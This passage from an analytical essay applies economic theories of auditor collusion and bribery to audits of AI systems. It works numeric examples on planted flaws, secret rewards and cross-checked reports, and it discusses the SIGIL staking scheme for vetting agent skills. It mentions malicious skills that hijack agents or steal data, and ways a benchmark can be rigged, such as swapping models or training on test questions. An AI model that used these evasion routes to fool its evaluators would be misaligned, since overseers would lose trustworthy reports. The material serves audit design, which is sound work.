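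Always telling the second auditor that it is second does not help either. The developer can match the reward by paying it 90, and the first auditor expects this, so it will lie for almost no payment.

Kofman and Lawarrée propose that the principal tell the second auditor only some of the time that it is second. An auditor who knows it is second also knows that the first has lied, so it wants at least 90 to keep quiet. The developer cannot tell whether the second auditor knows, and after bribing the first, it cannot profitably offer 90 to every second auditor. Some will therefore refuse the bribe and expose the first auditor, so the penalty can again deter collusion. In this example, if the principal informs half of the second auditors, their formulas imply that a reward of 90 and a penalty of 220 prevent collusion.

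They describe the failure of the simpler schemes as a knife-edge result, because a reward greater than the developer's loss would overturn it. More generally, a penalty does not deter people who are confident that nobody will report them.

Their scheme depends on the two auditors not talking to each other. They note that repeated dealings also make collusion more likely, and they think it reasonable to rule out communication when the principal has a very large pool of auditors. But AI evaluators are few, read each other's work, and may expect to meet again on the next model. The proof requirement is also hard to satisfy, because two evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and then nobody can say which should pay 60.

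### Testing the auditor with a known answer

An auditor can also fail by not doing the work. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010 working paper; final version 2012) begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night that the cash in the till matches the bills. Only Bob knows whether he has checked. If Ann pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report a mismatch without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but no reason to check either.

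In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he does not. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will get him paid.

Rahman also works this out for a monitor, Robinson, who watches a worker, Friday. The owner usually tells Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to be idle, and pays Robinson only if his report matches the instruction. Suppose Friday is told to work nine times in ten, and watching him takes effort worth 1. Robinson gets about 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting idleness. If he watches, he earns 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting the effort. He also earns 1 on average if he doesn't watch and always gives the same report, so slightly higher pay makes watching strictly better. The payment for the rare case has to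 be large because otherwise Robinson could do well by always reporting work.

Such tests are common. Rahman lists covert tests of US airport screeners, including images of bombs superimposed on their screens, and of police officers, whose departments dropped wallets of marked money near them to see whether they would hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, sometimes gives workers images whose quality is already known.

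For AI audits, a regulator could plant a known flaw in a model, or a false entry in a set of logs, and see whether the auditor reports it. The regulator would then know whether the auditor was right, whereas most reviewers can only offer an opinion. In the condition above, q can therefore be close to 1 and r close to 0, so a modest penalty can do much to deter collusion. An honest auditor might still miss a subtle flaw, so the regulator would need to plant ones that a competent auditor should find.

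A planted flaw is a weak test of collusion because Friday could tell Robinson what the owner had asked him to do. Rahman calls the failure to be collusion-proof a notable weakness of these contracts. He describes different payments that give Friday no reason to share the instruction for free, but in the two-person version Robinson can still pay him for it. Rahman says that a second worker would make a collusion-proof version possible.

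Planting a flaw in a developer's system would usually require the developer's help, and the developer could then warn the auditor. A regulator could avoid this by posing as a developer, submitting a flawed system, and hinting at payment for a clean report. Police investigators have similarly set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer protection for money. This might work for auditors of small AI products, who have many clients they don't know, but not for auditors of frontier models, because nobody can pose as one of the few companies that build them.

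### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether more monitoring reduces corruption, since it may instead give corrupt monitors more chances to collect bribes. The field experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Normally a village had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken chose some subdistricts at random and told their villages, before construction began, that an audit was certain. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Prosecution was possible but rare, so officials mainly had to fear public embarrassment, pressure to return the money and the loss of future projects.

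To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel each contained. His team also surveyed local prices and asked workers about their wages. They then compared the resulting cost estimate with the village's accounts to calculate the amount missing. Some material disappears from any road, so he built four short test roads to measure normal losses. Nobody told the villagers about the engineers in advance, and the engineers finished before the final round of audits. The experiment therefore measured mostly what officials did because they expected an audit.

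Missing spending averaged about 24% across the villages, and the certainty of an audit reduced it by about eight percentage points. In the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken calculated that this reduction more than justified the cost of the audits. The auditors' findings also correlated with the engineers', which suggests that the auditors were at least somewhat accurate.

Even when an audit was certain, almost 20% of spending was missing. Olken suggests this may be because the auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found evidence that would prove a crime. Raising p to 1 does not achieve much if being caught has few consequences. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives in the audited villages, perhaps as a substitute for the money they no longer dared to take. A developer that expects close checks on its test results might likewise look for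 an advantage that the tests do not cover.

Olken also asked villagers to do the monitoring. Sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money increased attendance by about 40%, but did not measurably reduce total missing spending. In other villages, the invitations came with anonymous comment forms. The forms reduced theft in some cases, but only when schools distributed all of them. When the village government helped hand them out, local leaders could direct them to their supporters. This is an example of steering, because officials could influence who commented without having to bribe anyone.

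The results of the Indonesian experiment tell us more about the frequency of audits than about collusion. Nobody penalised the government auditors for disagreeing with the engineers, so the experiment does not show how such a penalty would have affected their reports. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, finds in theory that how often an auditor makes observations does not matter if a colluding auditor can conceal evidence but not forge it. If the auditor can forge evidence, more frequent and more accurate observations both help. Village officials could get suppliers to inflate receipts, so Indonesia may have been closer to the case where evidence can be forged.

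### Auditors who stake money on their votes

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng et al., 2026) applies these ideas directly to AI software. It proposes SIGIL, a system for checking "skills", packages of instructions and tools that AI agents can load. Malicious skills can take over an agent or steal data. At least five auditors examine each new skill and vote on whether it is safe. Each auditor puts down a deposit, or stake, and votes count in proportion to the auditor's reputation. The system approves a skill if at least 60% of the weighted vote is for "safe".

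Auditors who vote with the committee's verdict get a reward, up to a fixed base amount. Those who vote against it lose twice the base amount. If someone later produces evidence that an approved skill is malicious, a new audit can reverse the verdict. The auditors who approved the skill then lose money and reputation, and part of that money goes to the auditors who voted against the skill and to the person who brought the evidence.

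Shen and colleagues offer a proof that honest voting is the only equilibrium of a single round, even when developers can offer bribes. The proof assumes that one auditor considers a bribe while the other 19 vote truthfully, and that the bribe is smaller than the penalty for voting against the committee. The result follows immediately from these assumptions, because an auditor who took the bribe would always be in the minority and lose more than the bribe. But no sensible developer would bribe this auditor anyway, since one vote in twenty would not change the verdict.

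A developer that wants approval has to buy enough votes. Suppose a committee has five auditors with equal, maximum reputations, and the base reward is 1. An auditor who expects the other four to be honest gives up 1 and loses 2 by lying, so it will want a bribe of more than 3. Bribing three auditors therefore costs the developer a little over 9, compared with an ordinary publication fee of 5. Their votes make up 60% of the total, so the skill passes. The three then collect their rewards for voting with the majority, and the two honest auditors pay the penalty.

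If each of the three already expects the other two to take bribes, the bribe needed to sway it falls further. Its own vote will decide the verdict, so it will be on the winning side either way, and a tiny bribe can be enough. The threat of a new audit raises the bribe needed, but an auditor that has received 3 can pay the later penalty of 2 and still profit, unless it places enough value on the reputation it would lose.

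These sums could be very small. The most expensive audit method that Shen and colleagues tested used, per skill, just under 3% of the monthly allowance on a $20 subscription, or about 56 cents' worth. If the base reward only covered that cost, the three bribes would total about five dollars, far less than a skill that steals passwords could earn.

SIGIL's immediate penalty is a weak defence against collusion because it depends on disagreement with the committee, whose members are the people the developer would bribe. While most members are honest, the penalty usually falls on false votes, but once the developer has bribed a majority, it falls on true ones. Shen and colleagues state that they assume an honest majority, weighted by reputation, and their simulations keep to that assumption. In one, 20%, 30% or 40% of 20 auditors colluded over 100 rounds, and the committee's accuracy improved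 as the colluders lost reputation. In another, with 15 honest auditors and 5 malicious ones, fully honest auditors went from 100 tokens to about 189 over 600 rounds, while the malicious ones who voted correctly 30% of the time lost everything. These results are good evidence that the scheme can weaken a dishonest minority, at least in simulation.

In the simulations, heavy penalties also hurt honest auditors who make mistakes. At the chosen penalty of twice the base reward, auditors who were right only 65% to 70% of the time lost money. At four times the base reward, even an auditor who was right 80% of the time lost about 65 of its original 200 tokens over 600 rounds. Such a penalty might lead honest auditors to avoid difficult cases, the ones that most need an audit.

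The later audit could be an independent review if different people, chosen after the first vote, carried it out. But in SIGIL it normally happens only when someone challenges an approved skill, and a challenger who is wrong has to pay for it. Shen and colleagues leave routine re-auditing for the system's members to decide, so the chance that an unchallenged approval is re-audited could be zero.

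## What an auditor must know and be able to prove

Rewards, penalties and second opinions discourage an auditor from hiding a problem it has found, but they help much less when an honest auditor misses a problem because it doesn't know enough. The developer may be just as pleased with that auditor's report.

### What readers can infer from a clean report

Suppose 20 of every 100 AI systems are unsafe, and the auditor never flags a safe one. An honest auditor that finds 30% of the unsafe systems flags 6 and passes the other 14, along with the 80 safe ones. Since 14 of its 94 clean reports are wrong, a system that passes still has about a 15% chance of being unsafe, not far below the 20% chance before the audit. An honest auditor that finds 90% of the unsafe systems passes only 2 of them, so 2 of its 82 clean reports are wrong, and a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being unsafe.

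More generally, if u is the share of systems that are unsafe and d is the share of those that the auditor finds, the chance of danger after a clean report is

u(1 − d) / (1 − ud).

Readers who will accept a 5% chance that a system that passed its audit is unsafe need an auditor that finds at least 79% of unsafe systems if one system in five is unsafe, and about 95% if half are.

Now suppose the more capable auditor takes bribes and hides two of every three problems it finds. It finds 18, reports 6 and passes 14 unsafe systems. People who read its reports are as badly off as people who read the reports of the honest auditor that finds 30%.

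A developer with an unsafe system is better off with the ignorant auditor. If an adverse report costs the developer 100, it expects to lose 90 with the capable auditor but only 30 with the ignorant one. It also doesn't have to bribe anyone or worry that the auditor will talk. A reviewer may later show that the clean report was wrong, but it can't punish the auditor for lying, because the auditor didn't lie.

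The audience could fine the auditor even for an honest mistake. Suppose a reviewer checks every report and catches 70% of the wrong clean ones, and the fine is 50. Over 100 audits, the ignorant auditor can expect to pay 490 in fines and the capable one 70, so the ignorant auditor has reason to spend up to about 4 more per audit on better tests. That incentive may be worthwhile, although such fines also encourage hedging.

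A competent auditor can deliberately avoid learning about problems. Cont, in *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information*, quotes a 1959 study by Melville Dalton, who found that safety and health inspectors usually telephoned before a visit so that they would not see unsafe practices they would feel obliged to report. Nobody had to pay these inspectors, and their reports could have been entirely true. The calls were collusion if the managers understood them as a favour, but not if the inspectors just wanted an easy day. Bac and Kucuksenel model this kind of collusion, in which the agent gets the supervisor to stop monitoring. An AI evaluator who accepts a week for work that needs a month is in a similar position.

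A developer that is confident in its system should prefer the capable auditor, because a 2% chance of danger will reassure customers more than a 15% chance. If readers knew how good each auditor was, choosing a poor one would look suspicious. But they usually see only the reports, and the two auditors' clean reports may look alike. Publishing how many planted flaws each auditor has caught would help readers compare the auditors.

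Most economic models take the auditor's knowledge as given. Asseyer (2020) instead studies a principal that can influence what the supervisor learns about the agent. A regulator that could demand access for auditors would have this influence.

### Evidence that an auditor can only hide

An auditor that knows about a problem may still be unable to prove it. Cont distinguishes evidence that the auditor can hide but not forge, evidence that it can forge with the agent's help, and claims that it cannot back up. Economists call the first two *hard information* and the third *soft information*.

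The production engineer in Tirole's example counts faulty parts. He can hide a faulty part but cannot produce one that does not exist, so collusion can only suppress evidence of real faults.

This example uses invented numbers and a simplified version of Cont's reasoning. Suppose proof of a fault costs the developer 100, an inconclusive audit costs it 40 because customers remain wary, and proof of good safeguards costs it nothing. Half the value of any side payment is lost in the transfer. If the auditor can only hide evidence, it can help a developer with a fault only by claiming that it found nothing conclusive. This saves the developer 60, so by the bribery condition the audience must pay the auditor 30 for each proven fault. If 10 audits in 100 prove a fault, the rewards total 300.

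The audience can also avoid paying the reward by treating the two reports alike. If a report of "nothing conclusive" hurts the developer as much as a proven fault, the developer has no reason to hide the fault. The disadvantage is that sound developers also suffer whenever an auditor reports nothing conclusive. In Cont's model, paying the reward is better when the auditor's evidence is fairly accurate, and treating the reports alike is better otherwise. One of the two methods always makes an auditor worth having in the model if the auditor costs nothing to employ.

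### Evidence that a developer can help to forge

In Kofman and Lawarrée's work on collusion, the auditor's evidence can be wrong, and the auditor can falsify it with the agent's help. Cont gives the example of an audit report based on documents that the manager selected beforehand. The auditor and agent can therefore produce a favourable result as well as withhold evidence.

In the same example, a developer with a fault saves the full 100 if the auditor forges proof of good safeguards, so the reward for reporting the fault rises from 30 to 50. An auditor with an inconclusive result can now help the developer too, because forging the same proof saves the developer 40. The audience has to pay that auditor 20 to report the result honestly. If 10 audits in 100 end in proof of a fault and 70 are inconclusive, the rewards cost 1,900 in total instead of 300, and most of the money goes to auditors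 with inconclusive results. Cont assumes that auditors don't blackmail developers. If they do, these payments create the temptation to extort that Khalil and colleagues warned about.

The audience may decide that such an auditor isn't worth having. Cont calculates that the principal gains from employing the auditor only if its findings, when it finds anything, are right more than 1/(2 − k) of the time, where k is again the share of a side payment's value that reaches the auditor. If half the value is lost, the auditor has to be right more than two-thirds of the time, and if only a tenth is lost, more than 91% of the time. If nothing is lost, no fallible auditor is accurate enough. The required accuracy is higher for forgeable evidence because a weak signal is not very informative and the pair can also alter it.

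The distinction also affects how often to audit. Kessler finds that more frequent observations help only when the auditor can forge evidence, which suggests that an audience should find out whether the auditor can do so before paying for more evidence.

### When the auditor can only assert

An auditor with soft information can report anything without anyone's help. In another passage from Dalton's study, a factory solution was about three times its proper strength and flowing at twice the expected rate, but the chemists who regularly sampled it recorded that everything met the laboratory ideal. An auditor who can make unsupported claims can sell a false clean report, or invent a problem on its own to collect a reward.

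Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, showed that soft information can remain useful even when the supervisor and the agent collude, contrary to what Tirole expected. Baliga's scheme requires the agent to know what the supervisor found, so that the principal can ask them both and compare their answers. The table adapts this scheme to an audit in which an adverse report costs the developer 100 and half of any side payment is lost.

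| What the two say the auditor found | Developer gets | Auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both say a problem | −100 | 50 |
| Both say no problem | 0 | 0 |
| Their answers differ | −100 | 0 |

If the auditor reports a real problem, the developer loses 100 whether it confirms the finding or denies it. A small extra fine for disagreement would give it a reason to confirm. If the auditor invents a problem, an honest developer contradicts it and the auditor earns nothing. To buy the auditor's silence, the developer would have to pay at least 100, which is everything it stands to save. The two also can't profit by inventing a problem together, since the auditor would gain 50 and the developer would lose 100. The auditor would need the same reward of 50 if it had proof, so soft information costs the principal no more than hard information in this model, which is Baliga's main result.

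The table shows weaknesses in the scheme. An auditor that expects the developer to deny a real problem earns nothing by reporting it, so it may as well keep quiet, and the developer then loses nothing. Silence can therefore persist without a bribe, although the auditor would rather they both told the truth. An auditor that found nothing can also threaten to claim a problem, since a false claim would cost the developer 100 and the auditor nothing.

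*Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows how a principal can rule out an unwanted agreement of this kind when there are no side deals. The principal offers a supervisor who contradicts the agent a bet on the agent's costs, with odds that are attractive only if the supervisor saw what it claims to have seen. An audience would need some later evidence about the AI system to offer a similar bet.

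### Why economists disagree about soft information

These results differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what hinders a corrupt deal. In Baliga's model, the obstacle is that side payments lose value. If they kept their full value, the reward would have to equal everything the principal saved by learning the truth, so the supervisor would be no use.

Baliga also assumes that the supervisor makes no mistakes and learns either the truth or nothing. Cont shows, in agreement with Baliga, that soft information is then as good as evidence the supervisor can hide but not forge. Cont also shows that if the supervisor sometimes errs, soft information is only as good as forgeable evidence, and the supervisor must again be right more often than 1/(2 − k). An AI auditor certainly makes mistakes, so Cont's result for supervisors that err is more relevant.

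Faure-Grimaud and colleagues assume that side payments lose no value in transfer and still find soft information valuable. In their model, collusion is limited because the supervisor has only a rough idea of the agent's costs. The supervisor has to offer a deal without knowing exactly how much the agent stands to gain, and so cannot always arrange the lie that would maximize their combined gain. If the supervisor knew the costs exactly, the two would act as one person, and the principal would learn nothing from the supervisor's report. A supervisor who knew nothing about the costs would be no use either, so the most useful supervisor has partial knowledge of them.

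This isn't a good reason to keep AI auditors partly uninformed. In the theoretical model, the supervisor investigates the agent's cost, which also determines how much the agent would gain from a lie. In an AI audit these are separate facts, so an auditor can learn everything about whether an AI model is dangerous without learning how much the developer would pay to conceal it. Detailed knowledge of the AI model makes the audit more useful to readers, but detailed knowledge of the developer's finances may mostly help the auditor negotiate a bribe.

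Chiou (2017), in *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information*, finds that the disagreement also depends on whether the profitable lie hides bad news or invents good news. In Tirole's and Baliga's models, the supervisor may discover something that hurts the agent, and the profitable lie is to hide it. A supervisor with proof can do that as easily as one without, so the proof makes no difference. Chiou then supposes that the principal assumes the worst unless the supervisor discovers something in the agent's favour. Neither the supervisor nor the agent wants to hide such a discovery, and if it requires proof they can't invent one, so the principal gets honest reports without paying for them. If the supervisor's word is enough, however, the two can make the discovery up, and the principal has to pay the supervisor to admit that it found nothing.

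Regulators face a similar choice. If a developer may release a system unless an auditor finds it dangerous, the two can profit by hiding evidence of danger, and Baliga's argument has some force. If release instead requires an auditor to find the system safe, they can profit from a false finding of safety. This second rule protects the public when an honest auditor cannot decide, but it depends more on the auditor's unsupported word, because an auditor can often prove that a system did something dangerous and can hardly ever prove that it never will.

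Chiou finds that a supervisor's wish to impress future employers discourages collusion when discoveries that hurt the agent show the supervisor's skill, because hiding one would make the supervisor look less able. When discoveries in the agent's favour show skill, the supervisor and agent both want to invent them. An evaluator known for uncovering dangerous behaviour should therefore be harder to silence than one known for giving approvals.

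### What kind of evidence AI audits produce

Chiou gives experimental results as an example of hard information and subjective assessment as an example of soft information. AI audit findings include both kinds, and some that fall in between.

A reproducible transcript is close to hard evidence, which an auditor can hide but not forge. Suppose an auditor records the exact instructions that led a model to help with a cyberattack, together with the model version and its settings. Anyone with access to the same version can repeat the test. AI models often give different answers to the same instructions, so a single failed repetition proves little. But if the auditor claims that the model complied half the time, 20 attempts in which it never complied would be hard to explain. Without access to that version, nobody can check whether the auditor made the transcript up. The developer can therefore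 turn hard evidence into soft evidence by withdrawing the version that the auditor tested.

A developer can forge a benchmark score, the result of a standard set of test tasks, if the tests run on its own servers. It could substitute a more cautious model, train the model on the test questions or discard bad runs, and a colluding auditor could certify the result. The auditor could not easily produce the matching server logs without the developer's help. The developer might also rig the tests without telling the auditor, so how the auditor obtained the evidence matters as much as the score.

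An overall judgement that a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the aims its developer intends, is soft information. It rests on many observations that competent people weigh differently, and nobody can prove that the auditor privately reached a different judgement. Baliga's comparison of answers would be hard to apply here, because the developer may know every test result without knowing what the auditor concluded from them.

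Most audit reports combine these findings, so a dishonest auditor has some choice about where to lie. The auditor can reproduce every transcript accurately and then call the behaviour rare or unlikely to matter in practice. "We found nothing of concern" is also a soft claim, even if each test was rigorous, because readers can't see how hard the auditor looked. The claim is easier to check if the auditor publishes its list of planned tests before it starts, because readers can then see whether it dropped any.

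### What makes a contradiction meaningful

A reviewer can contradict an auditor only if the auditor has made a definite claim. It is nearly impossible to contradict "the model is broadly aligned", but much easier to contradict "this version complied with fewer than one in a thousand requests for help with cyberattacks". The auditor must therefore know which version it tested, under what conditions, and what it could not examine. Otherwise, the reviewer and the auditor may be describing different things.

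A reviewer who knows much less than the auditor can still catch a crude lie with a small independent check, but will probably miss a subtle one. Suppose an auditor tested a model thousands of times, saw it comply with 5% of dangerous requests, and reported that it refused them all. A reviewer who tries 60 similar requests has about a 95% chance of seeing the model comply at least once. If the model complied with only one in a thousand, the reviewer would have only about a 6% chance of exposing the lie with the same 60 requests.

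But the reviewer must have some evidence that does not come from the developer or the auditor. If it has only a file they prepared, a competent forgery will look like the file for a safe system. Unless the reviewer spots an inconsistency, it has no reason to object to a false clean report more often than to a true one. It could get independent evidence from its own tests, accident records, or the developer's employees, if they can speak to it freely.

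The reviewer's error rate also matters. Suppose the reviewer objects to 30% of clean reports on unsafe systems and 10% of clean reports on safe ones. The honest auditor that finds 90% of unsafe systems issues 82 clean reports, 2 of them wrong. On average, the reviewer would object to 0.6 wrong reports and 8 correct ones, so only about 7% of its objections would be justified. If the auditor had instead passed all 20 unsafe systems, about 43% of the objections would be justified, so most would still be mistaken.

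A reviewer that objects only when it has a transcript others can reproduce will rarely object wrongly to an honest audit of a safe system, though it may find fewer unsafe systems. To tell whether an auditor hid a safety problem or missed it, the reviewer also needs a record of what the auditor had seen when it wrote the report, such as test logs and notes given to a third party before the review began.

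## What the developer and the auditor do not know about each other

A developer that wants to buy an auditor's silence must decide how much to offer. In most of the examples so far this was easy, because both sides knew the auditor's reward and the developer's loss. In practice each may have to guess what the other would accept, and a bad guess can prevent a deal. This uncertainty therefore helps the audience, which may be able to increase it.

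### Bargaining over a false report

Laffont (1997), in *Collusion et information asymétrique*, lists three ways for a principal to prevent collusion: pay the supervisor more for the truth, reduce what the colluders stand to gain, or make their deals more costly. In Tirole's model, the agent knows when the supervisor has found something, so the two bargain with the same information. Tirole assumes that a deal loses some of its value, and Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, show where such a loss could come from. In their model, the colluders can enforce their deals at no cost through a go-between who works for both. But each colluder knows something that it cannot prove to the other, and the go-between has to make honesty about it worthwhile, which limits what the two can gain together.

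Suppose an auditor finds a safety problem, and an adverse report would cost the developer 100. Half of all auditors would hide the problem for a payment of 20, and the other half would want 80. A deal with either kind would benefit both sides, but the developer can't tell them apart. If it offers 80, every auditor accepts and it saves 20. If it offers 20, half accept and it saves 80 each time, or 40 on average. It therefore offers 20, and the auditors who want 80 report the problem. If the developer knew each auditor's price, it would pay that price and no auditor would report the problem.

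How much such ignorance helps depends partly on whether the colluders' secrets are related. Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2020) report in *Sweet Lemons* that early work, including Martimort and Laffont's, found that collusion need not harm the principal if the secrets are unrelated. In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, Laffont and Martimort (2000) studied people who share a public good and whose private information is positively correlated. They found that collusion does harm the principal in that setting, by preventing the efficient result that would otherwise be possible. A developer and an auditor have examined the same system, so much of what they know is related. The gaps in their knowledge of each other that hinder a deal are more likely to concern the auditor's conscience or the developer's finances.

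### A secret reward

Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, ask whether a principal should create this kind of ignorance on purpose. In their model, an agent decides whether to commit a crime, a monitor sees what it did, and the agent can pay the monitor to destroy the evidence. If the principal later finds out that the monitor lied, it is too late to punish the agent, but the monitor loses its wage. The principal draws that wage at random and tells only the monitor the amount.

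Suppose that in an audit L is again 100 and the audience always discovers a lie eventually, so an auditor that lies loses its whole reward. Side payments keep their full value, and the developer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If everyone knows that the reward is 75, the developer offers slightly more than 75, the auditor accepts, and the developer ends up almost 25 better off than with an adverse report.

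Now suppose the audience secretly draws the reward from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely. An offer of t succeeds if the reward is below t, so the developer's average gain is

(100 − t) × t/100.

This is largest at t = 50, where it is again 25. The audience has limited the developer to the same gain, but the average reward has fallen from 75 to 50.

The audience can do it more cheaply still. To keep the developer's gain at 25 or less, it has to make sure that no offer yields more. If F(t) is the share of auditors whose reward is below t, then (100 − t) × F(t) must never exceed 25. Rewards are lowest when it equals 25 for every offer up to 75, which means

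F(t) = 25 / (100 − t).

A quarter of auditors then get no reward, half get 50 or less, and nobody gets more than 75. The average reward is 75 − 25 ln 4, or about 40. The table shows the developer's average gain from different offers.

| Developer offers slightly more than | Known reward of 75 | Even draw from 0 to 100 | Cheapest secret draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 25 | 0 | 19 | 25 |
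| 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 75 | 25 | 19 | 25 |
| **Average reward** | **75** | **50** | **about 40** |

A simpler scheme gives a quarter of auditors nothing and the rest 75, for an average of about 56. Ortner and Chassang compare such two-level schemes to an elite class of inspectors who are harder to bribe. In a New York operation called Ampscam, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to pay them to approve poor work. A contractor who knew some inspectors were police had to choose between a bribe large enough to tempt anyone and a smaller one that might lead to arrest.

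The developer's gain from bribery matters because it affects whether the developer releases an unsafe system. Suppose an unsafe system would earn the developer 75 more than a safe one. With an honest auditor, the developer would gain 75 and lose 100, so it would choose the safe system. If it can recover 25 through bribery, it breaks even. Any scheme that limits the gain from bribery to 25 therefore removes the profit from the unsafe system. A secret, randomly drawn reward does this at an average of 40, while a known reward would have to be 75. If the unsafe system would earn only 50 more, the secret draw saves a larger proportion of the cost, because an average reward of about 15 replaces a known reward of 50.

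But a developer can also end up with an unsafe system by accident, in which case readers need the report to be true. Under the even draw, half the auditors accept the developer's offer of 50, so half of the adverse findings are still suppressed, compared with all of them under the known reward of 75. With the cheapest secret draw, the developer gains the same from every offer up to 75, so it might suppress anywhere from a quarter of the findings to all of them. An audience that wants every problem reported saves nothing with this method, because the developer can profit from bribery as long as some auditors have a reward below 100.

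### When the auditor names the price

If the auditor makes the take-it-or-leave-it offer, keeping its reward secret from the developer achieves nothing. The auditor knows its own reward, so if it also knows that an adverse report would cost the developer 100, it will ask for 100 whenever its reward is less than that, and the developer will pay to suppress the report. But the developer gains nothing from the bribe, so it still has no reason to choose an unsafe system. Ortner and Chassang choose at random who makes the offer, which reduces the developer's average gain from bribery.

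The auditor may not know how much an adverse report would cost the developer. Suppose the auditor earns a reward of 20 for an adverse report, and the developer's loss from one is equally likely to be 50 or 150. If the auditor asks for 50 to suppress the report, the developer always agrees, and the auditor gains 30 after giving up its reward. If it asks for 150, the developer agrees half the time, and the auditor gains 130 in those cases, or 65 on average. The auditor therefore asks for 150. Developers that would lose only 50 refuse, so readers see adverse reports that would have been suppressed if the auditor had known each developer's loss.

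An auditor that names the price may also demand money from a developer with a safe system. Ortner and Chassang find that this weakens deterrence, because developers may have to pay even if they behave well. If the auditor names the price half the time and can threaten a safe developer with a loss of 40, that developer expects to pay 20. A penalty of 100 for an unsafe system then deters only as well as a penalty of 80 would without extortion. Secret rewards do not change this effect.

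### When secrecy helps the developer

Auditors already differ in ways the developer can't see, and adding a random reward can help the developer. Suppose some have stronger consciences than others, and the share who will lie for x more than their reward is (x/100)². Then 4% would lie for an extra 20 and 64% for an extra 80. If everyone knows that the reward is 20, the developer does best by offering about 73 and gains 7.6 on average. If the audience instead secretly gives half the auditors nothing and the other half 40, the developer offers about 71 and gains 8.7. At that offer, 26% of auditors with a reward of 20 would accept. The developer benefits from the variation because cutting the reward to zero raises that share to 50%, while doubling the reward lowers it only to 10%.

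If the mix of consciences were different, the same variation would hurt the developer. Ortner and Chassang show that some secret variation in the reward is always worthwhile if the developer's best bribe under a known reward is at most half of L. This condition is more likely to hold when the audience has little to spend on rewards.

Readers of audits could learn from the reports even if they knew nothing about the auditors' consciences. Ortner and Chassang prove that a small change in the mix of rewards, at the same total cost, reduces misconduct if it would lead to more reports when agents' behavior stayed the same. Comparing the number of reports before and after a change is not enough, because the number can fall either when there is less misconduct or when less of it is reported. Their method suits an agency with hundreds of inspectors, but frontier AI systems probably get too few audits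 for it to work.

The auditor must also be unable to prove what its reward is. If an auditor with a reward of 70 could show the developer its contract, it could get an offer above 70 instead of 50. The developer could then assume that auditors who didn't show their contracts had low rewards. An unproven claim doesn't have this effect, since an auditor with a low reward would also claim a high one to get a bigger bribe.

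For this reason, and because unequal pay seems unfair, Ortner and Chassang suggest varying how closely the principal checks each monitor's reports. Every auditor could have the same fee of 100 at stake, while the chance of being caught in a lie ranged from zero to 75% and averaged 40%. The expected losses from lying would be the same as in the cheapest secret draw, but honest auditors would all earn the same. Each auditor would have to know how closely the audience was checking its reports, and the developer would have to not know. Contracts rarely specify how closely reports will be checked, so the auditor would have little evidence to show the developer.

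Through repeated dealings, the developer can learn about the auditor's secret reward. Under the even draw, an auditor that refuses an offer of 50 reveals that its reward is at least 50, so the developer can offer 75 next time. The audience could prevent this by making a new draw for each audit, but the developer would still learn about the auditor's character. Mookherjee (2020) points out that experts and the people they assess often have connections before the work begins, as credit rating agencies do with borrowers.

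A developer and an auditor who know each other can also make a deal before the developer decides whether to cut corners. The developer then risks little by asking, because it can behave well if the auditor refuses. Ortner and Chassang find that secret rewards still reduce the principal's costs in this case, but the best policy allows some misconduct. Inspectors who move between many sites have fewer chances to make such deals than an evaluator who works with the same developer for years.

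### A bonus that makes the developer suspicious

In Ortner and Chassang's model, the principal decides only what the monitor earns or how closely to watch it. Von Negenborn and Pollrich let the principal set the agent's payments as well, and find that it can then prevent collusion completely. As in Baliga's scheme, the principal asks both the supervisor and the agent what the supervisor found, but here it penalises both heavily if their answers differ. Beforehand, the principal picks one of the possible answers and tells only the supervisor which one. If both give that answer, the supervisor gets a bonus and the agent pays a charge.

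Suppose the auditor has found a problem, and an adverse report would again cost the developer 100. The audience tosses a coin to decide whether the bonus goes with "problem" or "no problem". The bonus is 110 and the charge is 220. Fixed payments, which don't depend on the coin, offset both on average. The table shows what each side gains or loses, before any bribe, if they say "no problem" instead of telling the truth.

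| Answer that carries the bonus | Auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| "Problem" | −110 | +320 |
| "No problem" | +110 | −120 |

The developer would like to collude when the bonus is on "problem", because the lie saves it both the loss of 100 and the charge of 220. But only the auditor knows where the bonus is, so no simple bribe works. If the developer offers less than 110, only an auditor whose bonus is on "no problem" will accept, and the developer then loses 120 on top of the bribe. Even if that auditor instead secretly paid the developer 109 to lie, the developer would lose 11. If the developer offers more than 110, both kinds of auditor will accept, but the lie is then worth only 100 to the developer on average, which is less than the bribe.

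The title *Sweet Lemons* refers to the economist George Akerlof's account of markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. A used-car buyer who may end up with a "lemon", or bad car, will not pay enough to persuade the owner of a good car to sell. In the audit, the lemon is the auditor who is eager to lie because the false answer earns the bonus.

Von Negenborn and Pollrich prove that this lets the principal achieve anything it could have achieved if the supervisor's finding had been public, and that the supervisor costs it nothing on average. They acknowledge that it is crucial to assume that bribes cannot depend on what the principal later pays or charges. If they can, the developer could promise the auditor 150 if the developer escapes the charge, while the auditor promises the developer 130 if it doesn't. An auditor whose bonus is on "problem" would gain 40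 by accepting. The other kind would lose 20 and refuse, so the developer would collude only with the auditor it wanted.

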